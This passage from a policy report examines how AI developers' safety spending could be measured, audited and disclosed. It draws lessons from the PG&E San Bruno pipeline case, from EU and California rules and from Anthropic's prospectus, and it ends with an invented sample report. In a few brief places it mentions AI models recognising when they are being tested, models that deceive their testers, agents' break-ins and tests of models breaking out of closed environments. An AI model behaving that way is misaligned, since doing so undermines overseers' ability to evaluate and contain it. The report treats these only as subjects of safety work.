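- If it does, there is a 25% chance that developers will use it.
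- If they use it, it will remove 20% of the risk from deception.

Multiplying the five guesses gives 0.01%, so the project costs $10 million per 0.01 percentage point. If every guess is twice what it should be, the true cost is 32 times higher, or $320 million. If every guess is half what it should be, the true cost is about $310,000. The errors would usually partly cancel out, but a donor who is too optimistic about one number may well be too optimistic about the others.

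More sophisticated models depend on similar guesses. In Li Gan's model, shifting compute to safety research lowers the risk by 24 or 11 percentage points, depending on the starting risk Gan assumes. If the shift cost $12 billion in both cases, each reduction of 0.01 percentage points would cost $5 million in the first case and almost $11 million in the second. Electric utilities also estimate risk reduction per dollar for their regulators, but they have records of past accidents to start from.

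There are good reasons to make such guesses anyway. A donor with $10 million has to spend it or keep it, and either choice implies a view about which use is best. Writing down the guesses lets other people challenge them one at a time. A critic may accept four of the five above but object that developers would never use a method that slowed their models down. A donor who says only that the project seemed promising is much harder to challenge. Donors who refuse to estimate results also tend to judge projects by whatever is easy to see, such as overhead.

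Rough estimates can also be good enough for choosing between options that differ enormously. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, reducing its risk by 0.01 percentage points prevents 800,000 deaths on average. If that reduction costs $10 million, each death prevented costs $12.50. A donor who could otherwise save a life for $5,000 should prefer the safety project unless the reduction actually costs more than $4 billion, which is 400 times the estimate. This conclusion would hold even if all five guesses were twice as high as they should be.

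But some plausible errors would overturn it. The project's chance of success might be 0.01% instead of 10%, and people have little experience telling such small probabilities apart. The effect could also be negative if the research helps developers build stronger models sooner. Almost any project that claims to reduce extinction risk, even a useless one, will look cheap by this calculation because the 800,000 lives make up for very low odds.

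Choosing the best estimate from a long list adds another error. Suppose twenty projects are equally good and a donor's guesses about them are too high or too low at random. The project that looks best will be the one the donor overestimated most. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it is worse when the estimates come from the people asking for the money.

Turning a guess into a number can also give it too much influence. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang and colleagues, 2024) argues that people find numbers easier to compare than other information, which makes them more sensitive to numerical differences when they make tradeoffs. A donor may prefer a project at $8 million per 0.01 point to one at $10 million, although the difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty. The donor may also ignore a written warning that the first team has never finished a project.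 A range from $300,000 to $300 million would make the uncertainty much easier to see.

Donors also have to be careful when they average over a range. Suppose the $10 million project is equally likely to avert 0.001 or 0.019 percentage point. It averts 0.01 point on average, so the price is $10 million per 0.01 point. Calculating the price in each case first, $100 million and $5.3 million, and then averaging gives about $53 million. This is the same mistake as averaging the two teams' costs per incident, and the error grows without limit as the effect in the worse case approaches zero.

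The unit works best for comparing projects on the same problem. Two projects that both address deception share the first two guesses, so these affect both prices equally and can't change which project is cheaper. A donor who thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 1% and one who thinks it is 50% should therefore rank the two projects in the same order, if they agree about the rest. Donors can also check some of the remaining guesses within a few years, by finding out whether a project produced a method that passed its tests and whether developers adopted it. If a donor recorded a 10% chance of success for each of fifty projects and only one succeeded, the next guess should be closer to 2%.

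## What regulators ask about safety resources

A regulator can require a company to state in advance how much it will spend on safety and later account for what it spent, while a donor can only request this. AI regulators have not required it, but California began requiring it of its gas and electric utilities after a disaster raised the question of where money for safety had gone.

### San Bruno and the missing pipeline money

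On 9 September 2010 a gas pipeline belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) burst in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. The explosion killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. Federal investigators blamed a badly welded section that PG&E installed in 1956 and an inspection programme that missed it.

PG&E is a private company, but the California Public Utilities Commission decides how much it may charge. Every few years the company forecasts what its work will cost, and the Commission approves rates to cover the costs it finds reasonable. PG&E may then move money between projects. If it spends less on maintenance than the rates allow for, shareholders gain in the short term, and customers have paid for safety work that the company may not do. AI has no close parallel, because nobody pays a developer a separate charge for safety.

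The Commission had long known that PG&E was not spending all of this money. In 1992 its own consumer advocates objected that the company had underspent on replacing old pipes. The Commission approved the full request anyway and recorded its "fervent hope that PG&E spends all of the money on the program". International Business Times' *PG&E $183 million of unspent funds approved for pipeline fixes* reports that, after the explosion, the Commission told a member of Congress that PG&E had spent $183 million less than authorised between 1987 and 1999, but the Commission did not know where the unspent money had gone.

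Two audits followed. The first covered the large pipelines that carry gas across the state. Morris, Foss and Reiger (2013), lawyers for the Commission's safety staff, relied on it in their *Opening Brief of the Consumer Protection and Safety Division*. The staff's auditor, Gary Harpster, found that from 1997 to 2010 PG&E had spent $156.5 million less than the Commission had authorised on these pipelines and the related storage. PG&E's expert, Matthew O'Loughlin, calculated that it had spent $304 million more. Brattle, the consultancy that prepared PG&E's analysis, maintains in its *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures* that spending equalled or exceeded the authorised amounts and that the audit was deficient.

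The two experts' results differ by $460 million, although both took nearly all their figures for actual spending from the same federal filings. They disagreed about the authorised amount. The Commission had mostly approved settlements that fixed PG&E's rates but did not specify how much was for maintenance or new pipes, so each expert had to infer it. Harpster relied on forecasts PG&E had made at the time. O'Loughlin often worked backwards from the revenue in the settlements, and for 2003 he used a forecast from 1996.

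| PG&E's spending compared with the authorised amount | Staff's auditor | PG&E's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, 2003 | $10.8m under | $32.8m over |
| All spending, 2004 | about $70m under | about $70m under |
| Capital spending, 2007 | $5.3m over | $51.4m over |
| All spending, 1997–2010 | $156.5m under | $304m over |

The Commission had taken the unusual step of writing down the amounts for 2004, and the experts agreed that PG&E underspent by about $70 million that year. The brief presents one side of the case, but this point doesn't depend on which expert is right. OpenAI's pledge has the same defect as the settlements, because nobody outside the company knows what amount the 20% refers to.

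PG&E's internal records were more damaging than either total. The best way to inspect a gas pipeline from the inside is to send a sensor-equipped device, called a smart pig, through it. PG&E inspected an average of 125 miles a year this way from 2005 to 2008, but only 26 miles a year in 2009 and 2010. It relied more on a cheaper method, digging up the spots most likely to have corroded. According to a 2008 document, its engineers "would strongly prefer to smart pig" the higher-stress pipelines, but this was "not financially viable at current funding rates". The company had also planned to replace 15 miles of these pipelines a year from 2000 to 2010, a total of 165 miles, but replaced only 25 miles over the whole period.

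O'Loughlin did not answer this evidence, because PG&E had not asked him to. According to Morris and colleagues, both sides accepted that the business had earned over $400 million more than its authorised return between 1997 and 2010. Even if O'Loughlin was right about the total, a company can overspend its budget and still inspect fewer pipes, so a regulator that looks only at spending figures will miss the drop in inspections.

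The second audit, in 2013, examined the smaller lines that deliver gas to homes and businesses. KPBS's *Audit* (2013) reports that PG&E collected more than $50 million for these lines between 1999 and 2010 that it did not spend on them. The auditor, Overland Consulting, could not say exactly where the money went, and blamed ineffective management. Claims Journal (2013) reports that PG&E disputed some of the findings and said it had recently spent more than it received.

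In April 2015 the Commission ordered PG&E's shareholders to pay $1.6 billion for operating its gas pipelines unsafely. The Los Angeles Times' *California regulators fine PG&E a record $1.6 billion in San Bruno blast* (2015) reports that PG&E's chief executive, Tony Earley, said the company didn't expect to appeal and had made progress but had more to do. Only $300 million of the penalty was a fine. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *CPUC Penalizes PG&E $1.6 Billion for Pipeline Violations* lists $850 million for pipeline safety improvements, $400 million in credits to customers and about $50 million for other safety measures. More than half of the penalty was therefore safety spending, and anyone who took PG&E's later safety budgets as a sign of its commitment would have been including money the Commission had ordered it to spend.

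### Comparing authorised with actual spending

In December 2014 the Commission ordered the large utilities to produce two annual reports. One would compare authorised with actual spending on safety and explain the differences. The other would compare the benefits a utility had promised from that spending with those it achieved.

The California Public Utilities Commission staff's *Safety-Related Spending Accountability Report for Pacific Gas and Electric* (2016) provides a first comparison of authorised and actual spending. In 2014 and 2015 together, PG&E spent $7.99 billion of the $8.06 billion authorised for safety-related work, a shortfall of 1%. Excluding the extra spending that it could later recover from customers, the shortfall was 3%. Spending on individual programmes was much further from budget.

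| Programme | Authorised | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas pipeline replacement, 2014 | $304.0m | $188.2m | −38% |
| Gas pipeline replacement, 2015 | $262.4m | $235.6m | −10% |
| Reservoirs, dams and waterways, 2014 | $79.1m | $49.1m | −38% |
| Major electrical emergencies, 2015 | $42.3m | $128.7m | +204% |
| Safety engineering and workplace safety, 2015 | $16.2m | $24.4m | +51% |
| All safety-related work, both years | $8,058m | $7,988m | −1% |

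As the emergency row shows, a safety total can include storm repairs as well as work that prevents accidents. A utility could therefore meet its safety budget exactly while replacing fewer pipes and suffering more emergencies. An AI developer's safety total would have the same problem if it included the cost of cleaning up after its agents' break-ins.

PG&E said it had spent less on pipeline replacement because it had begun to replace leaking service lines, the small pipes that run to individual buildings, instead of repairing them, and had taken money from the main replacement programme to do so. That may have been a sensible decision. The category that includes service lines went about $90 million over budget, while pipeline replacement fell about $143 million short, so the change probably explains most of the gap, but not all. Readers can assess PG&E's explanation only because the staff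 published the figures by programme.

From 2019 the California Public Utilities Commission required utilities to make the comparison themselves every year. Its *Phase Two Decision Adopting Risk Spending Accountability Report Requirements* (2019) covers units of work as well as dollars, so that a reader can see how much work the money bought. It also requires annual reports on 26 measures of safety performance. State law separately requires a utility to tell the Commission each year if it has redirected money authorised for maintenance, safety or reliability to other purposes.

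A similar duty would suit promises about computing power. If OpenAI had been required to report whenever it used chips pledged to superintelligence alignment for something else, outsiders would not have had to wait for Fortune's anonymous sources to learn about it.

The reports have not ended the disputes. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission found that PG&E's report for 2020 generally met the requirements, but the commission noted in a letter that the report did not identify cancelled, deferred or expanded projects. Cal Advocates, the state office that represents utility customers, responded to the 2023 report by listing the ten largest sums it considered unaccounted for, as well as work that PG&E had not completed. It also complained that PG&E had answered its questions inadequately.

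It is still hard to establish how much spending was authorised. In its review of the 2024 report, the California Public Utilities Commission (2025) describes PG&E's baseline as "imputed adopted costs", the same kind of inferred figure on which the experts had differed by $460 million. Ava Community Energy's *Evaluating the Drivers of PGE Electricity Rate Growth* (2026) recommends that the Commission publish approved spending in a consistent table. It also claims that the Commission doesn't regularly audit whether utilities spend the money as authorised, although the law requires it. Ava is a local power supplier whose customers pay PG&E to deliver their electricity, so it has an interest in tougher scrutiny, but publishing the table would cost little.

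### Risk reduction per dollar

A utility can spend exactly what the regulator authorised on work that does little to reduce risk. The Commission therefore also wanted utilities to estimate how much risk each dollar would remove. Voice of San Diego reports that each utility first submitted its own formula in 2015. A year later, the Commission and consumer groups said they could not follow the formulas and asked the utilities to use the same math. The Commission approved a standard method in 2018.

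Under that method, the risk from an event is its yearly likelihood multiplied by a score for its consequences. The score combines harm to people, interruptions to service and financial loss. A measure's "risk spend efficiency" is the reduction in risk over the measure's lifetime divided by its cost:

(risk before the measure − risk after it) ÷ cost

Suppose a power line has a 2% chance each year of starting a fire with a consequence score of 5,000. Its risk is 100 points a year. Insulating the line would cost $3 million and lower the chance to 0.8%, reducing the risk to 40 points a year. Over ten years, ignoring the discount that utilities apply to later benefits, the insulation removes 600 points of risk, or 200 points per million dollars.

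The Commission could use this result to rank the insulation against other projects, but not to decide whether it was worth buying, because nobody knew what a point was worth. In December 2022, the Commission decided to replace the measure with a benefit-cost ratio, in which utilities convert deaths, injuries and power cuts into dollars. If the fire would cause $50 million of harm, the insulation prevents an average of $600,000 of harm a year, or $6 million over ten years, which is twice its cost. Customers can understand this ratio more easily, provided they accept the dollar value it assigns to a death.

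Both measures depend on forecasts from the utility's own models. If the insulation lowered the chance of a fire only to 1.4%, the ratio would be 1 instead of 2. Large fires are so rare that the utility could wait decades to find out which forecast was right. The utility also has a reason to prefer the optimistic forecast, because it earns a return on capital projects such as insulated lines but not on ordinary maintenance.

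Choosing the measure with the highest ratio can also leave most of the danger in place. A $1 million measure that avoids $4 million of harm has a ratio of 4, and a $10 million measure that avoids $25 million has a ratio of 2.5. If the utility can carry out only one, the first leaves people better off by $3 million and the second by $15 million.

In August 2025, the California Public Utilities Commission (2025) added a requirement for four budget scenarios, at 85%, 90%, 95% and 100% of a utility's baseline cost forecast. A utility that has to say which work it would drop at each level reveals what it expects its last few million dollars to achieve. AI developers have never published this kind of marginal figure, which donors to AI safety need.

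In the same decision, the Commission set guidelines for the report comparing promised and achieved benefits, which it had ordered in 2014 and postponed in 2019. Staff had produced a first comparison of spending in under two years, but the guidelines for comparing results took more than ten. An AI regulator would have even less evidence to work with, since it has no record of past catastrophes.

### Did it make California safer?

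In November 2018 a worn hook on a PG&E transmission line broke and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. The staff's 2016 report covered electricity distribution, power generation, gas distribution and shared programmes such as information technology, but it excluded high-voltage transmission because a federal agency sets the rates for it. PG&E could therefore be within 1% of its authorised safety spending while a line outside the report was wearing out.

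The fire is not a fair test of the full system, because PG&E's annual reports began with 2020. By then wildfires had made both regulators and the company spend more. The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety (2021) published an independent audit of six utilities' wildfire spending. In testimony on PG&E's costs, Borden (2023) calculated that in 2021 the company spent 140% more than its authorised budget for cutting trees and other vegetation near its lines. That July a tree fell against a PG&E line and started the Dixie Fire, which burned almost a million acres.

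One fire doesn't show that the extra cutting was useless, since there might have been several more without it. But PG&E later replaced its most intensive tree-cutting programme with settings that shut off the power almost at once when something touches a line. The settings cost far less, so a reader who judged PG&E by its spending would have thought it was doing less about safety.

California's system has made it harder for a utility to collect money for safety and quietly spend it on something else, which was the complaint after San Bruno and a problem worth solving. There is much less evidence that the system has reduced accidents, because the Commission doesn't yet have the report that would compare the promised benefits with those achieved.

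### What AI rules ask about resources

Rules about safety resources can require a company to allocate enough, to tell a regulator how much it has allocated, or to publish the amount. California has versions of all three for its utilities. Only the European Union clearly requires AI developers to allocate enough, and it does not specify an amount.

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter promise that their management bodies will oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for managing severe risks. The resources must be appropriate to the risks and include staff, money, computing power, and access to information. An appendix on testing also calls for adequate computing budgets, staff, and time.

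This is the most direct statement about safety resources in any of the main AI rules, and it improves on a fixed share because the resources it requires grow with the danger. But "appropriate" is hard to enforce. The code is stricter about risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes a measure requiring companies to sort risks into tiers that "are measurable". The code has no similar requirement for resources, so a company that gives safety 2% of its research compute and one that gives it 20% could both claim the amount is appropriate.

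Signatories to the code send the European Commission's AI Office a document describing how they manage risks, including who is responsible for what, but the code doesn't require them to state each team's budget. The Commission can request more information from a developer and fine it for not complying, which puts it in a stronger position than the US senators who asked OpenAI about its 20% pledge and received no amount. If the Commission doubted that a developer's safety resources were appropriate, it could ask for headcount or compute figures, though the public might not see the answer.

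The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a voluntary reporting framework for the Hiroshima process, a G7 agreement on the conduct of AI developers. One of the framework's seven sections covers research and investment in safety. In it, the OECD asks how organisations advance work in areas such as security, robustness and interpretability, how they collaborate with others, and what they are doing about social and environmental risks. Companies answer in prose, and the OECD publishes the answers. The OECD does not ask how much they spend, so a company can answer the section fully by listing its research teams and grants. Adding fields for the amount spent and the definition of safety used would not require a new law.

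California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that build the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. In a passage that METR quotes, the law requires each of them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets danger thresholds, tests its models, protects them from theft and oversees its own compliance. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state. None of these duties requires them to set aside or disclose any amount of money, computing power or staff time.

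SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. If a developer announced that 20% of its compute went to preventing catastrophes when it knew the true share was 2%, California's attorney general could plausibly argue that it had violated this rule. The case would be much weaker if the developer had reached 20% by counting mixed-purpose work generously, because the law doesn't define safety spending. A developer can also avoid this legal risk by not publishing a figure.

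New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to resemble California's law. The act gives developers less time to report serious incidents than California's law does and creates an office to oversee developers, but it doesn't require them to report a safety budget either.

| | Must allocate resources to safety | Must tell a regulator the amount | Must publish the amount |
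|---|---|---|---|
| California's utility rules | Yes, for approved work, with freedom to move money for good reasons | Yes, by programme | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Yes, "appropriate" resources | Only if asked | No |
| OECD framework | No | No | No, but describes research and investment |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | No | No |

Similarly, when METR compared twelve developers' own safety policies in December 2025, it found nine common elements, including danger thresholds, protection against theft and conditions for halting development. The amount of resources behind these commitments was not among them, though several of the commitments can fail for lack of resources. For example, a policy may promise tests before each release, but if models arrive every few weeks and the testing team stays the same size, each test will probably be more superficial.

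Lawmakers may have left resources out on purpose, because rules about thresholds and safeguards concern what a company does, which affects safety more directly than what it spends. But when rules leave resources out, a regulator learns about a shortage only after it has led to poor testing or an incident, as California did with PG&E's inspections.

### What accounting rules add

Large developers have to publish audited cost figures only in their financial reports. US accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research and development cost for each year, and the international rules that many companies elsewhere use require much the same. Neither set of rules requires a company to say what the research was for, so the cost of studying deceptive models and the cost of improving a chatbot's humor go into the same total.

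Much safety work also falls outside the R&D total. Companies generally book the cost of running a product as a cost of revenue, which would normally include the cost of classifiers that check customers' requests. They usually count lawyers and policy staff under administration. A reader who knew the exact safety share of R&D therefore still could not calculate a company's total safety spending from it.

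New US rules will require companies to break down their main expense lines by type of cost, such as pay and depreciation, in annual reports for financial years that begin after 15 December 2026. This will help outsiders see how much of a developer's research budget goes on people, but not what those people do.

Another US rule could apply more directly to safety spending. Public companies have to disclose each business segment's significant expenses if the chief executive, or whoever else allocates resources, regularly receives those figures. If an AI company's chief executive received a figure for safety costs every quarter and the amount was large enough, the company might have to publish it. This gives a company that wants to keep the figure private a reason not to prepare it for its chief executive, the person who most needs it.

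Lawmakers can use securities rules to make companies disclose spending on a specific social problem, as they do with planned spending on pollution controls. But a similar rule for AI safety would probably also cover only amounts that matter to investors. A safety budget too small to affect profits might therefore stay secret, even though the public would want to know how small it was.

### Anthropic's prospectus

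Anthropic's prospectus is the first extended look at what a leading AI developer tells investors about safety when it is legally liable for misleading them. Reuters reviewed a draft in September 2026, before the public filing on 26 October. The draft did not disclose how much Anthropic was spending on safety research, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). Safety is also not among the three main costs that Tom's Hardware lists from the public version.

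Anthropic was far more exact about spending on chips than on safety. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company plans to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips in the coming years. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that it also gave a figure for a public-interest programme, committing $200 million to work with governments on the economic effects of AI. A figure for safety would have fit alongside these.

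In the draft, Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" and said its returns were unclear. Both statements are believable. Safety research may prevent a lawsuit or a ban, but nobody can predict how much revenue it will protect. Anthropic also said it had to divide limited funds among computing power, expensive AI talent and safety. It wrote that it believed the market would reward reliable and secure AI, which is a hope rather than an estimate of returns.

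The claim about limited funds is harder to accept at face value. According to the public filing, as quoted by the blogger Zvi, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. At 6% of research compute, safety would have received roughly $356 million in half a year, less than 0.3% of those reserves. Anthropic could have paid for several times as much safety research from its reserves, although it has promised much of its cash to chip suppliers. Computing power and skilled people were probably the tighter limits.

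The public filing puts Anthropic's workforce at about 5,300 in September, according to Zvi. The more than 100 people Anthropic moved to safety and security in November were therefore around 2% of its employees.

Investors learned much more about the risks than about the cost of preventing them. Risks took up about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of the draft, compared with 48 on the business. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had used about 38 of 277 pages for risks in its prospectus. The length of a risk section is weak evidence of concern about safety, because a company is harder to sue over a risk if it warned investors about it. Some of the warnings are still informative. Anthropic told investors that models may recognise when they are being tested, and called this a "significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

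Where the filing does connect safety with money, it mostly describes the cost of failure. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a warning that Anthropic may have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". An investor needs to weigh that expense against the cost of avoiding it, but Anthropic gave no figure for either.

Anthropic also treated delay as a business risk. It wrote in the draft that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also warned in the public filing that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Investors could conclude that slow releases would hurt the company and fast ones might be dangerous, but they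 have little guidance on how Anthropic would choose.

Zvi concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, without waiting for its competitors. Perhaps that autumn's incidents changed its plans, or perhaps a short delay was always compatible with what it had told investors. Either way, readers could not reliably tell from the filing what the company was willing to give up.

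Future accounts won't show the cost of that delay under safety either. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's agreements to buy computing power from SpaceX's AI business will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December. At that rate, six weeks cost about $4.3 billion whether Anthropic uses the chips to train a new model, serve customers or run safety experiments. The accounts will record the payment as compute, and any revenue Anthropic loses because its next model is late won't appear in them.

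## What a usable safety spending report would contain

To interpret a safety figure, readers need to know what the company counted, which total it divided by, how much it had planned to spend and who checked the result. Climate reporting rules already require many companies to publish such details about their environmental spending, and researchers have proposed ways to measure how AI developers use their chips and staff. A safety spending report could borrow most of its fields from these rules and proposals.

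### An invented report

The tables below show how the invented company from the first chapter might report on its third year. All the numbers are made up.

| Invented company | Year two, as published | Year two, restated | Year three, planned | Year three, actual | Share of total, year three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research compute | $300m | $400m | $600m | $480m | 4% of research compute ($12,000m) |
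| Safety research staff (full-time equivalents) | 200 | 220 | 270 | 252 | 21% of research staff (1,200) |
| Cost of those staff | $120m | $132m | $162m | $151m | 21% of research staff costs ($720m) |
| Outside testers | $10m | $10m | $20m | $19m | |
| All safety spending | $430m | $542m | $782m | $650m | 3.6% of all costs ($18,000m) |
| Not counted above: mixed-purpose compute | $500m | $500m | $600m | $720m | 6% of research compute |
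| Not counted above: classifiers on customers' requests | $0 | $0 | $50m | $60m | 2% of compute for customers ($3,000m) |

| Field | Entry for year three |
|---|---|
| Counted as safety | Alignment and interpretability research; tests that can delay a release; from this year, tests of whether models can break out of their closed environments |
| Not counted | Content moderation, ordinary IT security, classifiers on customers' requests |
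| Mixed-purpose work | Any safety job that the company also expects to make models more capable |
| Period | All jobs in the calendar year |
| Outputs | 60 tests for dangerous capabilities, 3 of which delayed a release; 14 papers |
| Outcomes | 4 serious incidents, compared with 6 in year two; reason for the fall unknown |
| Uncertainty | Safety probably had between 3.7% and 4.5% of research compute |
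| Checked by | An outside auditor, who checked the compute and staff figures but not whether the models are safe |

### What counts, and counting it once

The report should list what the company counts as safety spending, so that readers don't assume a budget spent largely on moderators pays for research into catastrophic risks. It should also give amounts for what the company leaves out. A reader comparing the invented company with a rival that counts its classifiers can then add the $60 million for classifiers and find that safety spending is 3.9% of all costs instead of 3.6%.

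The amount of mixed-purpose work matters even more. Counting the $720 million of mixed-purpose work as safety would raise safety's share of research compute from 4% to 10%. Readers who don't know the mixed-purpose amount can't tell how conservative Anthropic's 6% was.

Climate reporting shows how much the definition matters. IFRS S2, the IFRS Foundation's climate disclosure standard, has applied to financial years since January 2024. It requires companies to disclose how much capital they deploy towards climate-related risks and opportunities. *IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures Accompanying Guidance* (2023) gives examples of measures, such as the percentage of annual revenue invested in research on lower-carbon products. The standard leaves companies so much freedom that one total can combine flood defences with a profitable new line of electric cars. A similar rule for AI would let a developer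 add the cost of preventing misuse to the cost of a security product it hopes to sell.

The EU has a stricter system, the taxonomy, which lists economic activities and sets criteria for calling them environmentally sustainable. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2178* (2021) requires companies to report the share of their capital spending that goes to such activities. An activity is "eligible" if it is on the list and "aligned" only if it also meets the criteria. An AI rule could treat every test for dangerous capabilities as eligible but count as aligned only those whose results could delay or change a release.

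This would also limit relabelling, which will get worse if investors or regulators start to reward a high safety share. A company that renamed an ordinary evaluation as a safety test would raise its eligible total but not its aligned total. However, somebody would have to write the criteria and revise them as research methods change.

The European Commission also requires companies to explain how they avoided counting the same spending twice. If an activity serves several environmental objectives, a company can list it under each but must count it only once in the total. An AI developer with a $40 million project on models that deceive their testers could reasonably list it under both alignment and evaluations, but a reader who added the two lines would get $80 million. Grants can also be counted twice if a developer and the research group it funds both report the money.

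When several activities share a production facility, companies under the EU rules must divide it among those activities using criteria that suit the production process, and explain the basis for the split. Under the same approach, Anthropic could divide its shared compute itself but would have to disclose its method.

The taxonomy's exemption for small activities would defeat the purpose of a safety report. Since an amendment of July 2025, companies don't have to assess activities that together account for less than 10% of the relevant total, as long as they report that spending separately as non-material. Under a similar exemption, Anthropic would not have to assess the 6% of its research compute that went to safety.

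Rules like these also can't guarantee that a company with impressive environmental spending has a good environmental record, as Cho, Freedman and Patten's study of voluntary disclosures suggests.

### Money, compute and staff

Readers who see figures for only one of these three resources may mistake it for the company's whole effort. Chan and colleagues propose measures of research automation that cover all three, and assess how feasible each would be to collect and how sensitive the information is. A safety report could use these measures too.

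| Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers, by team | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Also changes with funding and the job market |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Hours don't show the quality of the work |
| Compute used for each activity | Moderate to high | High | Companies may sort activities differently |
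| Capital share of R&D spending | High | Moderate | Can rise because of automation, bigger training runs or waste |

Unlike the total in Olson's estimate, their headcount leaves out business staff and people who build products on top of existing models.

For compute, they suggest separating the stages of training, evaluation, experiments, staff use of AI agents and chatbots, and service to customers. Safety is not one of the categories, so a company could publish the whole breakdown without revealing what share went to safety. A safety report would have to divide each category into safety, mixed-purpose and other work.

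The capital share is the cost of research compute divided by all R&D spending. If we count only compute and staff, it is 94% for all of the invented company's research and 76% for its safety research. The lower figure doesn't show whether the safety researchers have enough chips, so the company could also report how much compute they requested and did not get. If OpenAI had reported this, it would have exposed the shortage in its Superalignment team much sooner.

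### Totals, periods and plans

A report that prints the total beside each share would make it harder to confuse research compute with all compute, as Bloomberg did with Anthropic's 6%. The total should also match the company's accounts. The European Commission requires companies to link their capital spending figures to lines in their financial statements, and an AI developer could do the same for its compute bill. The report should cover the whole year so that the company can't base its figures on a quiet week between training runs.

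The planned figures show whether the company kept its promises. The invented company's spending rose, but it spent 20% less on safety compute than it had planned. Readers would see only the increase if the report left out the plan.

IFRS S2 is a useful model for reporting longer-term promises. It requires a company with a climate target to state the measure, the part of the company it covers, the period, the base period for measuring progress, and any milestones. The company must also say whether the target is absolute (a total amount) or an intensity target (a ratio to something such as revenue), explain any revisions, and say whether a third party has validated the target.

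OpenAI's 2023 pledge would have been much clearer in this form. OpenAI would have had to say that the 20% was an absolute target rather than an intensity target that would grow with the company. It would also have had to list any milestones. If it had left that line empty, the Superalignment team would have had warning that most of the compute might come late or not at all.

The EU taxonomy lets a company count capital spending on an activity that doesn't yet meet its criteria if management has approved a published plan to meet them, normally within five years. If the plan then fails to meet the conditions, the company has to restate the shares of spending it reported earlier. A developer could similarly count chips it is buying for a future safety programme, provided it had to remove them from past reports if the programme never started.

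### Restating earlier years

In year three, the invented company expanded its definition of safety work to include tests of whether its models can break out of their closed environments. It had run such tests in year two as well, using $100 million of compute and 20 staff, but had not counted them. Readers who compared the published 3% for year two with 4% for year three would think that safety's share of research compute had grown by a third, but under the new definition it was 4% in both years.

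When a company changes its calculations, the European Commission requires it to restate its figures and explain why the new method is more reliable and relevant. The IFRS Foundation's *Revision of preceding period estimated amounts* (2024) explains that, under international sustainability standards, a company that gets new information about an amount it estimated for the previous year has to publish a revised figure, the difference from the old one and the reason. In ordinary accounts, by contrast, a changed estimate affects only the current year and later ones.

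Most investors and other users who commented on this proposal supported it. Many companies, audit firms and accounting standard-setters worried that updating old estimates might cost more than it was worth in some cases and make audits harder. They also thought it was unclear how to tell an updated estimate from a corrected mistake. The cost objection is weaker for computing jobs, because a developer that keeps its logs can run a new classifier over last year's jobs fairly cheaply. It can't do the same for staff time unless it recorded what people were working on.

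The company should never restate its planned spending. The IFRS Foundation allows companies to revise a forward-looking figure only if they do not use hindsight, but a safety report could keep the planned amount as first published.

### Outcomes and cheap precautions

A report should list outputs and outcomes beside spending so that readers don't mistake the spending for a result. The invented company had two fewer incidents than the year before and says it doesn't know why. Without that admission, many readers would credit the safety budget for the drop, and some would divide the budget by two to get a cost per incident prevented.

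A spending report can also make a company look worse for finding a cheaper way to do the same job. Suppose a developer replaces a $50 million monitoring system with a $1 million filter that catches as many misuse attempts. Its safety spending falls by $49 million, and readers who compare the totals may think it has become less careful. The company should be able to list this as a saving if tests confirm that the filter works as well. It could also list precautions that take time rather than money, such as delaying a training run by six weeks.

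This only partly solves the problem, because journalists will still quote the total in headlines. It would help more if regulators did not reward spending for its own sake. A company that expects a penalty when its safety budget falls will be slow to replace the $50 million system with a cheaper one.

### Putting the amounts in perspective

Even a correct number may mean little to someone who has never seen a developer's budget. In *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016) tested a remedy they call perspectives, short sentences that use ratios, ranks or changes of unit to explain a measurement. They found that perspectives helped people remember numbers and notice implausible ones.

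Choosing a good comparison is hard because a writer can compare the same figure with many things. *To Put That in Perspective* (Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein, 2018) gives the example that 695,000 square kilometres is about the size of Texas. Riederer and colleagues ran randomised experiments with more than 1,000 people to find out what makes such a sentence useful, and the benefits for comprehension lasted six weeks.

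The invented company could write that its $480 million of safety compute cost about as much as 15 days of its research computing. It could also write that the money would pay the salaries of several thousand teachers, which is just as accurate but makes the budget sound enormous. The form should specify the comparison so that companies can't pick a flattering one. Comparing the amount with the company's own total and with the previous year would be enough.

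### Checking a compute share from job records

An auditor should first check the denominator, the company's total research compute. A company that uses 3% of its research compute for safety could report 4% by leaving a quarter of the total, all of it capability work, out of its records. The auditor can multiply the number of chips by the hours they were available, subtract idle time, and compare the result with the logged jobs and cloud providers' bills.

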